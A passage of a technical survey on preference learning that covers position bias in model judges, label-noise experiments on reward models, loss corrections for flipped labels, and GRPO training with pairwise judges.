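The result of a comparison can also depend on which answer comes first, a problem that scoring each answer separately avoids. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) showed that swapping the answers could reverse a model's verdict even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore their order.

The order of the answers still affects model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. They favoured the first answer on average, and small models such as Qwen2.5-7B did so most strongly. But a judge that favours neither position on average can still be unreliable. If it picks whichever answer comes first on half of the pairs and whichever comes second on the other half, the two biases cancel out in the average even though the order decides every verdict.

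Order can also affect whether a judge acts on a serious flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs machine learning research proposals with copies that contain a planted flaw. Models often chose the original in only one of the two orders, usually the one where it came first. Those correct choices were rarely guesses. The more capable models identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of their explanations for them, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the most visible position biases, did so in 92%.

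Averaging over both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, works less well here. If a judge picks the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other, the average is a tie, even though the judge found the flaw in one of them. In Xing's attention model, the order seems to change both the judge's attention and the default.

People seem to favour one position less than models do. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with the sides randomised, and found no significant preference for either position. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Neither study had the same person judge a pair in both orders, so order may still matter for individual pairs. Position can also have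 a large effect when the options are identical. In a classic experiment that Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

### Response times and gaze

In the experiment with tilted bars, response times gave information about the size of the gap that single choices did not. The experimenters had set the true gap, so Xing could calculate how many bits of information each measurement gave about it. One bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

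A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The second figure is low because each gap occurred equally often in both directions, so the left bar was chosen about half the time whether the gaps were large or small. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is little for a single trial but far more than the choice carried.

Psychologists often explain the link between speed and strength with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two thresholds and the person chooses. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this to reward learning, with thresholds at 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. The average evidence at the moment of choice is then P(A wins) − 1/2. It also equals the gap multiplied by the mean response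 time, because the fluctuations average out. Hence

reward gap = [P(A wins) − 1/2] / mean response time.

If A wins 73% of the time and the mean response time is 0.23 units, the gap is 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A more cautious judge would wait for more evidence, which would raise both A's win rate and the mean response time. Response times could therefore help distinguish a cautious judge from a large gap, which win rates alone cannot do.

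This assumes that response time measures the decision, but when the answers are written, people spend much of that time reading. De Langis and colleagues recorded what people read by blurring the text and having them uncover it with the mouse. Pairs of annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word, 7% more than the 315 spent by pairs who agreed. In the experiment with the bars, times for the hardest and easiest choices differed by 57%.

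Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref to treat an annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences. They found that response time was not a useful signal, but agreement among the four annotators was. The timing data may have been too contaminated, because the annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons.

Gaze has similar limits. In the experiment with bars, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

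Reading behaviour also differs between chosen and rejected texts. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found that the eye movements of 24 people differed between preferred and non-preferred answers. In the mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues, people skipped more of the text in answers they rejected, especially near the end, where a judge could miss an important error or correction.

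Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze to predict which of two answers people preferred. Accuracy rose from 55% with the text alone to 64%. The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test pairs. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. The predictions work largely because people spend more time on the answer they prefer. This signal can replace a missing label, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

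## Experiments on reward models: corrupted labels and other ways of fitting

Judges make mistakes, but a reward model learns from thousands of choices, and many of the mistakes may cancel out. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of a dataset's pairs, train on the result, and test on pairs with their original labels. Other experiments keep the original labels and change the loss, or give the model more information than which answer the judge chose.

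### Why moderate noise does little harm

Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability p, and someone then flips a random share ε of the labels. A now wins with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies every lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, but the same answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. With unlimited labels for each pair, a developer could therefore still rank the two answers correctly even if 40% of the labels were flipped. A smaller lead takes more labels to detect, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

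| Flipped labels | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. As the formula implies, their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% instead of reversing.

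That range overstates the models' performance, because random guessing gets half of the pairs right. A model with an original accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. If it kept 79%, its accuracy would be only 55%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied how flipped labels affect the trained policy. They used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter model for summaries and dialogue, and judged the results with a larger reward model. Below 30% noise, flipping ten more percentage points of the labels lowered the policy's win rate against the untuned model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, where the labels contain no information. A larger KL weight did not protect the policy.

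Noise rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. With half of the labels replaced, average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. For plain choices between two options, a random label is right half the time, so this 50% noise rate amounts to flipping about a quarter of the labels.

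### Accuracy falls more slowly than the margin

Wu also trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels flipped. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the test pairs. With 30% flipped, it lost 4.5 points but was still above 61%, and with 50% flipped, its accuracy fell to chance.

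The average margin, which is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, fell much sooner than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halves when 16% of the labels are flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on whether each pair's margin is positive, so the average margin can halve while the model still gets almost as many pairs right.

The formula for flipped labels predicts most of these results. For a pair fitted on its own, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the reward gap by at most 1 − 2ε. A gap of 3 should halve when about 15% of labels are flipped, and a very small gap at about 25%. The smaller model's gap halved within this range. The larger model's gap took more flipped labels to halve than it should in an ideal fit, possibly because a single pass through the data was too short for the model to reach its full margin on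 the original labels. Wu also estimated the 33% from a fitted curve, with no measurement between 30% and 50%. It would be rash to extrapolate from these two models to the much larger reward models that developers use.

Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong even before any are flipped. If the figure is 12%, flipping a random 30% of the labels leaves about 35% wrong, since some of the flips correct an error.

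As label noise increased, the smaller model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% noise. At 50%, where the labels carry no information about quality, the scores were tiny but still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), so a policy trained on them could learn to write longer answers.

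To test whether label corruption affects which answers a reward model picks, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each model pick the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Selection by reward models trained on the original labels improved this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as label noise increased and vanished at 50%. The scoring model may exaggerate the decline because it shares biases with the other models trained on the original labels. Every corrupted model also gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the maximum of 64 numbers tends to exceed the maximum of two, so a rising reward is not evidence that the answers are improving.

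A developer could detect the corruption by comparing the model's predictions, pair by pair, with those of a model trained on clean labels, but few developers have such a model. In Wu's tests, this comparison detected 20% noise every time and 10% noise 64% of the time.

### Close calls and clear cases

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their margin. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips.

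Wu's explanation is that the model learns mostly from close pairs. Once the model scores the two answers in a clear pair far apart, a correct label barely changes it, while a close pair still produces about half the maximum gradient. This explanation covers only correct labels. A flipped label on a clear pair contradicts a confident prediction and produces nearly the maximum gradient in the wrong direction, so the loss function alone would suggest that flipping clear pairs does more harm than flipping close ones.

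Repetition probably protects the model. The features that make one answer clearly better, such as coherence or relevance, also appear in many other pairs with intact labels, which can outweigh the flipped ones. Subtle differences appear mainly in close pairs, and Wu flipped all of the closest ones, so the model learned those differences backwards. The result also suggests that judges' choices on close pairs contain real information, since reversing random choices would have changed nothing.

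Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between types of noise, including one that affects close calls most. But their simulated judge chose the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), where a larger γ makes the judge less reliable. This judge is wrong at most half the time, even on the closest pairs, so its errors weaken the preference for the better answer without reversing it. Errors on close calls are more harmful when judges share a bias, such as a preference for the more confident of two nearly equal answers, because most labels can then favor the worse answer.

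### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can adjust the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a correction that applies to reward models as well as to DPO. Write ℓ(A) for the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and ℓ(B) for the loss when it favours B. If the recorded winner is A, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(A) − ε · ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

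To check that it works, suppose the original label favoured A. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)² · ℓ(A) − (1 − ε)ε · ℓ(B) + ε(1 − ε) · ℓ(B) − ε² · ℓ(A)] / (1 − 2ε).

The terms with ℓ(B) cancel. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the remaining terms simplify to ℓ(A), the loss on the original label.

This guarantee applies to an average over many labels. For a single label, let g be the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. Because ℓ(B) − ℓ(A) = g, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(A) − εg/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as g grows. For a pair with one label, the corrected loss therefore pushes the gap wider even more strongly than the ordinary loss does, and only opposing labels on the same or similar pairs can limit the gap.

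An older remedy, label smoothing, does the opposite. It treats each label as (1 − ε) of a vote for the recorded winner and ε of a vote for the loser, which gives the loss ℓ(A) + εg. This stops the gap from growing beyond log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 for a flip rate of 20%. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the result is biased, because the log odds are no longer those of the original preferences. A third option puts the flips into the predicted probability:

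loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(g) + ε · σ(−g)].

Christiano and colleagues assume that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 5% in this formula. The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap in favour of its winner when ε is 20%.

| Loss | Model confidently disagrees with the label (g = −3) | Undecided (g = 0) | Confidently agrees (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
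| Unbiased correction | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Flips in the probability | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The last loss gives little weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction by the model, which helps if the prediction is right but makes the mistake harder to correct if it is wrong.

No correction restores the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the bound on the error in the policy's parameters grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it the same at a 40% flip rate takes 25 times as many labels as with no flips, as in the table of flip rates.

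### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Suppose there are two pairs of answers, one short and one long, and judges would prefer the better answer in each pair 80% of the time. No labels flip on the short pair and 40% flip on the long one, so the recorded win rates are 80% and 56%. A developer who knows only the average flip rate of 20% would correct both rates by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, which gives 100% for the short pair and 60% for the long one. The true reward gap is 1.39 for both pairs, but the corrected gaps are infinite for the short pair and 0.41 for the long one. Without correction, the gaps would be 1.39 and 0.24.

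*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own flip rate. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the loss that includes flips in the probability and estimates the flip rate ε by logistic regression on the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between the flip model and the policy.

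The labels alone can't determine both the preference probability p and the flip rate ε. Replacing p by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so "A is better and judges usually get it wrong" fits as well as "B is better and judges usually get it right". FA-DPO avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes that the flip rate is a simple function of a few features and fits the flip model early, when the policy has learned broad patterns but has not yet memorised errors. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out this early stage lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

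The main experiments flipped labels according to features of the pair and measured how often the policy's implied reward ranked clean test pairs correctly. These are the results for UltraFeedback with a model of 1 billion parameters:

| Flipped labels | DPO | Best of four other methods | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

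With 40% of labels corrupted, the unbiased correction with a fixed rate did worse than plain DPO, at 47.7%. When ε is set to 40%, the correction adds 2 to the push on every pair, which is four times the ordinary push on an undecided pair.

FA-DPO had a large advantage in this test because the simulation flipped every label for which a logistic formula exceeded a threshold, and FA-DPO fits a logistic formula to similar features. Errors that follow such a rule are much easier to correct than a distracted person's errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues did reduce the advantage by giving the method only the length features. The results without added flips are a better guide to natural noise. In that setting, FA-DPO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, but its policy beat the starting model 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO's.

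Some methods drop suspicious labels instead of modelling the flips. Pan and colleagues train a reward model on scores for single answers and compare each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. Each update leaves out a set share of the labels, those that disagree most with these predictions. On PKU-SafeRLHF with simulated noise, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. It worked best when the share left out was about equal to the share of noisy labels, which a developer would have to guess. Like Cleanlab's flags, the method can treat a minority's sincere choices as errors. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the pairs in the Bradley-Terry loss instead of dropping them, with the aim of doing well on a chosen target dataset.

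### Regression on scores

Unlike scores, a single choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one is than the other. Wang and colleagues had collected both scores and choices for the same answers, so they could directly compare training on each. They trained a regression model to predict each answer's helpfulness score and Bradley-Terry models on the choices, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

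The researchers coded the strength of each preference (slightly better, better or much better) as m = 1, 2 or 3, and tried two ways of using it:

margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(g)

The margin loss asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger. Its weakness is that m has no natural unit, so there is no reason why "much better" should mean 3 points of reward. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the dataset. Wang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models that started from the finished regression model. Their RewardBench scores were:

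| Training | From Llama | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss scored too close together to separate on RewardBench, which has only 2,985 tasks. Using the strength of preferences seems to matter more than the choice between scores and comparisons. Regression also avoids the arbitrary zero point that comparisons leave for each prompt, at least if judges apply the same scale to every prompt.

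Models that read both answers together did worse, scoring 88.1 when they wrote out a comparison before naming the winner and 90.0 when they only named the winner. A preference model can represent more than a reward model can, but here it had fewer than 7,000 pairs to learn from.

The data were also unusually clean. Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements, then dropped any pair whose remaining judgements were far apart or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement between judges from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, largely by removing disagreement, so the results don't show which method works best when judges disagree.

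In principle, the scaled loss could help with such conflicts. In the earlier example, 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, and the ordinary fit ranked A first. If slight preferences counted once and strong ones three times, A would get a weight of 0.6 and B 1.2, so B would come first. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "much better".

### Classifying answers as winners and losers

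Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If so, the Bradley-Terry model is one option among many. As an alternative, they split each pair, label one answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single answer. They use the classifier's log odds as the reward.

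The classifier ignores which opponent an answer beat, but it can still recover the Bradley-Terry reward. With equally many winners and losers, the ideal classifier's log odds are log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)], where p₊ and p₋ are the answer's probabilities among winners and among losers. This matches Pukdee and colleagues' formula for the Bradley-Terry reward when winners and losers are independent. In other cases, the classifier's score follows the answer's Borda score instead.

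Splitting the pairs also affects the zero point, because adding a constant to both answers' scores now changes the loss. For a prompt with one pair, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. Zero is then the midpoint between the two answers that judges happened to compare, so scores for different prompts still don't share a standard of quality.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with classification in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with error rates from 5% to 38% and most errors on close pairs. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and classification did better above that. Since people disagree about a quarter of the time or more, this result favours classification.

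However, picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, while training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward gaps. A classifier might still do well in that kind of training, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

Sun and colleagues also had the judge compare answers to different prompts. This worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Comparing across prompts would also give their scores a common zero point. But the judge was simulated and had a score for every answer, so it could easily compare any two. People might struggle with some of these comparisons, such as a good poem against a mediocre tax calculation.

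### Ties and preference strength

Judges often want to say that two answers are equally good or that one is only slightly better, but the standard loss can't represent either judgment. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two levels the same and discarded the rest.

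Liu, Pan and colleagues turn each label into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use

loss = −Z · log σ(g) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−g),

where g is the reward gap between the first answer and the second. A clear win for the first answer is 1, a clear loss is 0 and a tie is 0.5. "Slightly better" becomes 0.75. For a single label, the loss is lowest at a gap of log[Z/(1 − Z)], which is 0 for a tie and 1.10 for "slightly better". Only clear wins and losses still push the gap towards infinity.

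The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If it does, labels on a finer scale reduce the noise without changing the expected loss. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With only two options, labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If judges could also declare a tie, the same average could come from labels of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, with a variance of 0.06. In experiments with simulated labels, reward models became more accurate as the scale became finer, both on data similar to the training data and on new kinds of data. Including some ties helped even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

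However, the assumption confuses how much better an answer is with how many people would prefer it. Everyone may agree that an answer with one fewer typo is slightly better, in which case the share is 100%, not 75%. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore suggest telling judges that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This makes the numbers consistent, but judges then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

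ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems instead of giving numbers to the levels, and trains the reward model so that stronger preferences get larger gaps in reward. It ranks comparisons only within groups of similar ones, since a slow response to a long text may indicate the same strength of preference as a quick response to a short one. The main difficulty is finding a reliable source for the ranking. Response times, for example, failed on MultiPref.

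### Several numbers for each answer

None of these methods can represent a loop, because each still gives an answer a single number. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give each answer a list of numbers, called a preference embedding. In the simplest version, A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂. The log odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

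Swapping the answers reverses the sign, a property called antisymmetry, so the probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to 1. Longer lists use the sum of several such terms.

Three points equally spaced around a circle can represent the loop in which each answer beats the next 60% of the time. Suppose A is at (0.684, 0), B at (−0.342, 0.592) and C at (−0.342, −0.592). Then s(A, B) = 0.684 × 0.592 − 0 × (−0.342) = 0.405, which is the log odds of 60%. The same calculation gives 0.405 for B over C and for C over A. Embeddings with enough numbers per answer can reproduce any set of log odds among a finite set of answers.

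The method also takes less compute than a model that reads two answers at once. Scoring ten answers takes only ten passes through the network, and simple arithmetic then gives all 45 win probabilities.

The researchers' model learned the preferences in data they had built to contain cycles, while Bradley-Terry models did little better than chance. Their model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, by up to 5.6 percentage points. Cycles probably don't explain the RewardBench gain, because each task there has one correct choice between two answers. The model's more flexible output may have been easier to train.

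Embeddings include the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If the second number is always 1 and the first is the reward, s(A, B) becomes r(A) − r(B). This makes it hard to tell from a fitted embedding how much of a preference is cyclic. To measure this, a developer can write the log odds as a reward gap plus a remainder, with each answer's remainders averaging zero over its opponents. The reward then captures as much of an overall ranking as it can, and the remainder contains the cycles. The win probabilities can serve as payoffs in Nash learning, but a method that needs one score per answer must average them, which removes the cycles.

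### Does accuracy predict a useful reward?

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on held-out pairs, which can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained on the same data performs. Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers differ greatly. The accuracy of DPO's implied reward fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the policy's win rate against its starting point fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy to 51.9%, almost chance, but lowered the win rate only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

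These figures are for DPO, where the reward and the policy are the same network. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study separate reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and prove that even a perfectly accurate one can teach very slowly. The reason is in the gradient. A language model turns an adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, into a probability. Raising the logit of answer y changes the expected reward at the rate

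π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − average reward].

If the policy's usual answers all have rewards close to their average, these rates are all small and the policy hardly changes. How much it changes depends on the variance of the rewards under the current policy, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Suppose a policy produces responses A, B and C equally often, and their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. At the start of training, the second model pushes the policy away from C about 60 times as fast. With enough training and no KL penalty, the more accurate first model would lead the policy to A, and the second only to B. But developers stop long before that, and with a KL penalty, the first model's small score gaps would also limit how far the policy can move.

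Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix the first model, but not one whose scores are far apart for most answers and close together for those that this policy writes. A different policy might write answers that the same reward model separates well, so Razin and colleagues conclude that a reward model can't be evaluated separately from the policy it will train. Picking the best of several answers, however, depends only on their order, so the losses in Wu's test with 64 answers came from wrong rankings and not from shrunken margins.

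## Experiments on policies trained with pairwise rewards

A reward model can fail to distinguish between the answers a policy currently writes, so several papers from 2026 instead use a language model as a judge during training. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them, and the results become the rewards.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt:

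advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. As in PPO, a limit on the size of each step keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

Suppose a judge compares four answers with one another, and they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is √1.25, or 1.12, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the variance, which gives 1.16 and 0.39.)

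Answers are compared only with others in their group, so four excellent answers produce the same advantages as four terrible ones. This lets a weak policy learn from the best of its bad answers, but the reward doesn't measure progress, because the average number of wins per answer is always 1.5. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore use the training reward only to check that the computation works, and measure progress on a separate benchmark.

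Three answers that beat each other in a loop give no training signal. Each answer has one win, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) If a fourth answer beats all three, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training still makes the policy more likely to produce the fourth answer.

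The main argument for comparing answers rather than scoring them separately is that separate scores bunch together as a policy improves. They may all fall between 0.8 and 0.9, for instance. In an example from *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored the same answers repeatedly, and its scores for a single answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Dividing the scores by their small standard deviation then magnifies these random differences.

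Pairwise comparisons can also turn noise into advantages. Comparing every pair of four answers produces six wins, which cannot be split equally. If the answers are equally good and the judge must always pick a winner, its random choices therefore produce advantages as large as real differences would. These errors average out over many prompts, unlike a consistent bias. Allowing ties helps, because four answers that always tie get 1.5 wins each and an advantage of zero.

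### Which answers to compare

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. An answer's reward is its win rate, which estimates how often it would beat another answer from the current policy. This makes training a form of self-play, but without the mixing step that lets Nash-MD converge.

A single-elimination tournament among eight answers needs only seven comparisons, because each one removes one answer. Yang and colleagues give an answer one point for every match it wins. The champion gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four none. The corresponding advantages are 2.02, 1.07, 0.12 and −0.83, respectively.

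An answer's reward depends heavily on the draw. Even if the judge never errs, the second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, and it then gets the same reward as the worst. When preferences form a loop, the draw determines the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the tournament, although each would have two wins if every pair were compared. Yang and colleagues reduce the role of luck by repeating the tournament with new draws and adding up the points.

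Zhang and colleagues use seeding instead. The policy writes one of the eight answers by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The resulting ranking determines the tournament draw, so that the strongest answers meet in later rounds. The judge makes 14 comparisons in total, each in both orders.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a method that requires less compute. They divide the eight answers into four random pairs and judge each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, they leave both answers out of that update. Otherwise, the loser gets a fixed penalty and the winner gets a reward, which is smaller if the winner is longer than the shortest winning answer. They add a bonus for answers that differ in meaning from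 others in the group. The second-best answer again has a one-in-seven chance of facing the best, in which case it counts as a failure.

At the other extreme, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, compare every pair separately on each of three to five criteria written for the prompt. Every answer then has one win rate per criterion. Criteria count for more if they are important, separate the current answers well and don't duplicate other criteria. The method then constructs an ideal from the highest weighted win rate on each criterion and an opposite from the lowest. The reward is

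distance from the opposite / (distance from the opposite + distance from the ideal).

| Method, for eight answers | Comparisons | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0 | 8 |
| Random pairs, both orders | 4 | 8 |
| One single-elimination tournament | 7 | 7 |
| Seeded tournament, both orders | 14 | 28 |
| All pairs | 28 | 28 |
| All pairs on each of four criteria | 28 | 112 |

### Comparisons against separate scores

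Shen and colleagues ran the widest test. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with more than a dozen methods and evaluated the policies on four benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separate score (GRPO) | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Single-elimination tournaments | 76.6 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
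| Win rate over all pairs | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

They also fed separate scores into the MatrixReward formula, which gave an average of 57.9. Comparing answers instead of scoring them separately therefore added about five points with the same formula. The advantage was larger with an older policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The win rate over all pairs reached an average of 48.0, against 38.3 for separate scores.

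However, the gains were concentrated on two benchmarks. Training on win rates beat training on separate scores by 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.4 on WildBench and 1.0 on WritingBench. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, scores also come from a judge comparing each answer with another model's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge both in training and on all four benchmarks. A policy may therefore have learned to write answers that this judge picks in side-by-side comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant style sways model judges most in such comparisons. Shen and colleagues did not ask people which answers they preferred, so we can't tell from their results whether the answers improved or only suited the judge better.

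The largest differences are in ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate closed models' work on two tasks, planning trips and writing research reports, and then applied reinforcement learning. On trip planning, the policy trained with tournaments beat reference solutions 41.8% of the time. Training on separate scores with GRPO left the win rate at 16.4%, the same as after imitation. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% with tournaments and 25.2% with GRPO.

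In the tournaments, the judge saw the policy's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, but when it gave separate scores, it saw only the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the comparisons themselves. The figures for research reports count only finished reports. The policy trained with tournaments finished 99 of 100, while the one trained on separate scores finished 17, so its 25.2% is based on only those 17 reports.

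Using the same judge for training and evaluation is a smaller concern here. Qwen3-Max supplied the training rewards, but the travel results average its verdicts with those of Claude 4 Sonnet. If Claude's verdicts had shown no difference between the two policies, Qwen3-Max's would have had to show a gap of about 50 points to produce the reported average. People also agreed with the model judges on 73.9% of outcomes, although this doesn't show which policy people favoured in the other cases. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, too. On open-ended travel requests, a "core business metric" that they don't define rose from 69% to 80%.

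Cao and colleagues found smaller gains when they trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters. A judge rated the consistency of the character's style in the largest model at 4.99 out of 5 after training with comparisons, and 4.88 after GRPO with separate scores. The model's ratings for general answer quality were 2.60 with comparisons and 2.51 with scores, both well below its 3.11 before this training. The smallest model's general quality was much worse with comparisons (2.25) than with scores (2.99).

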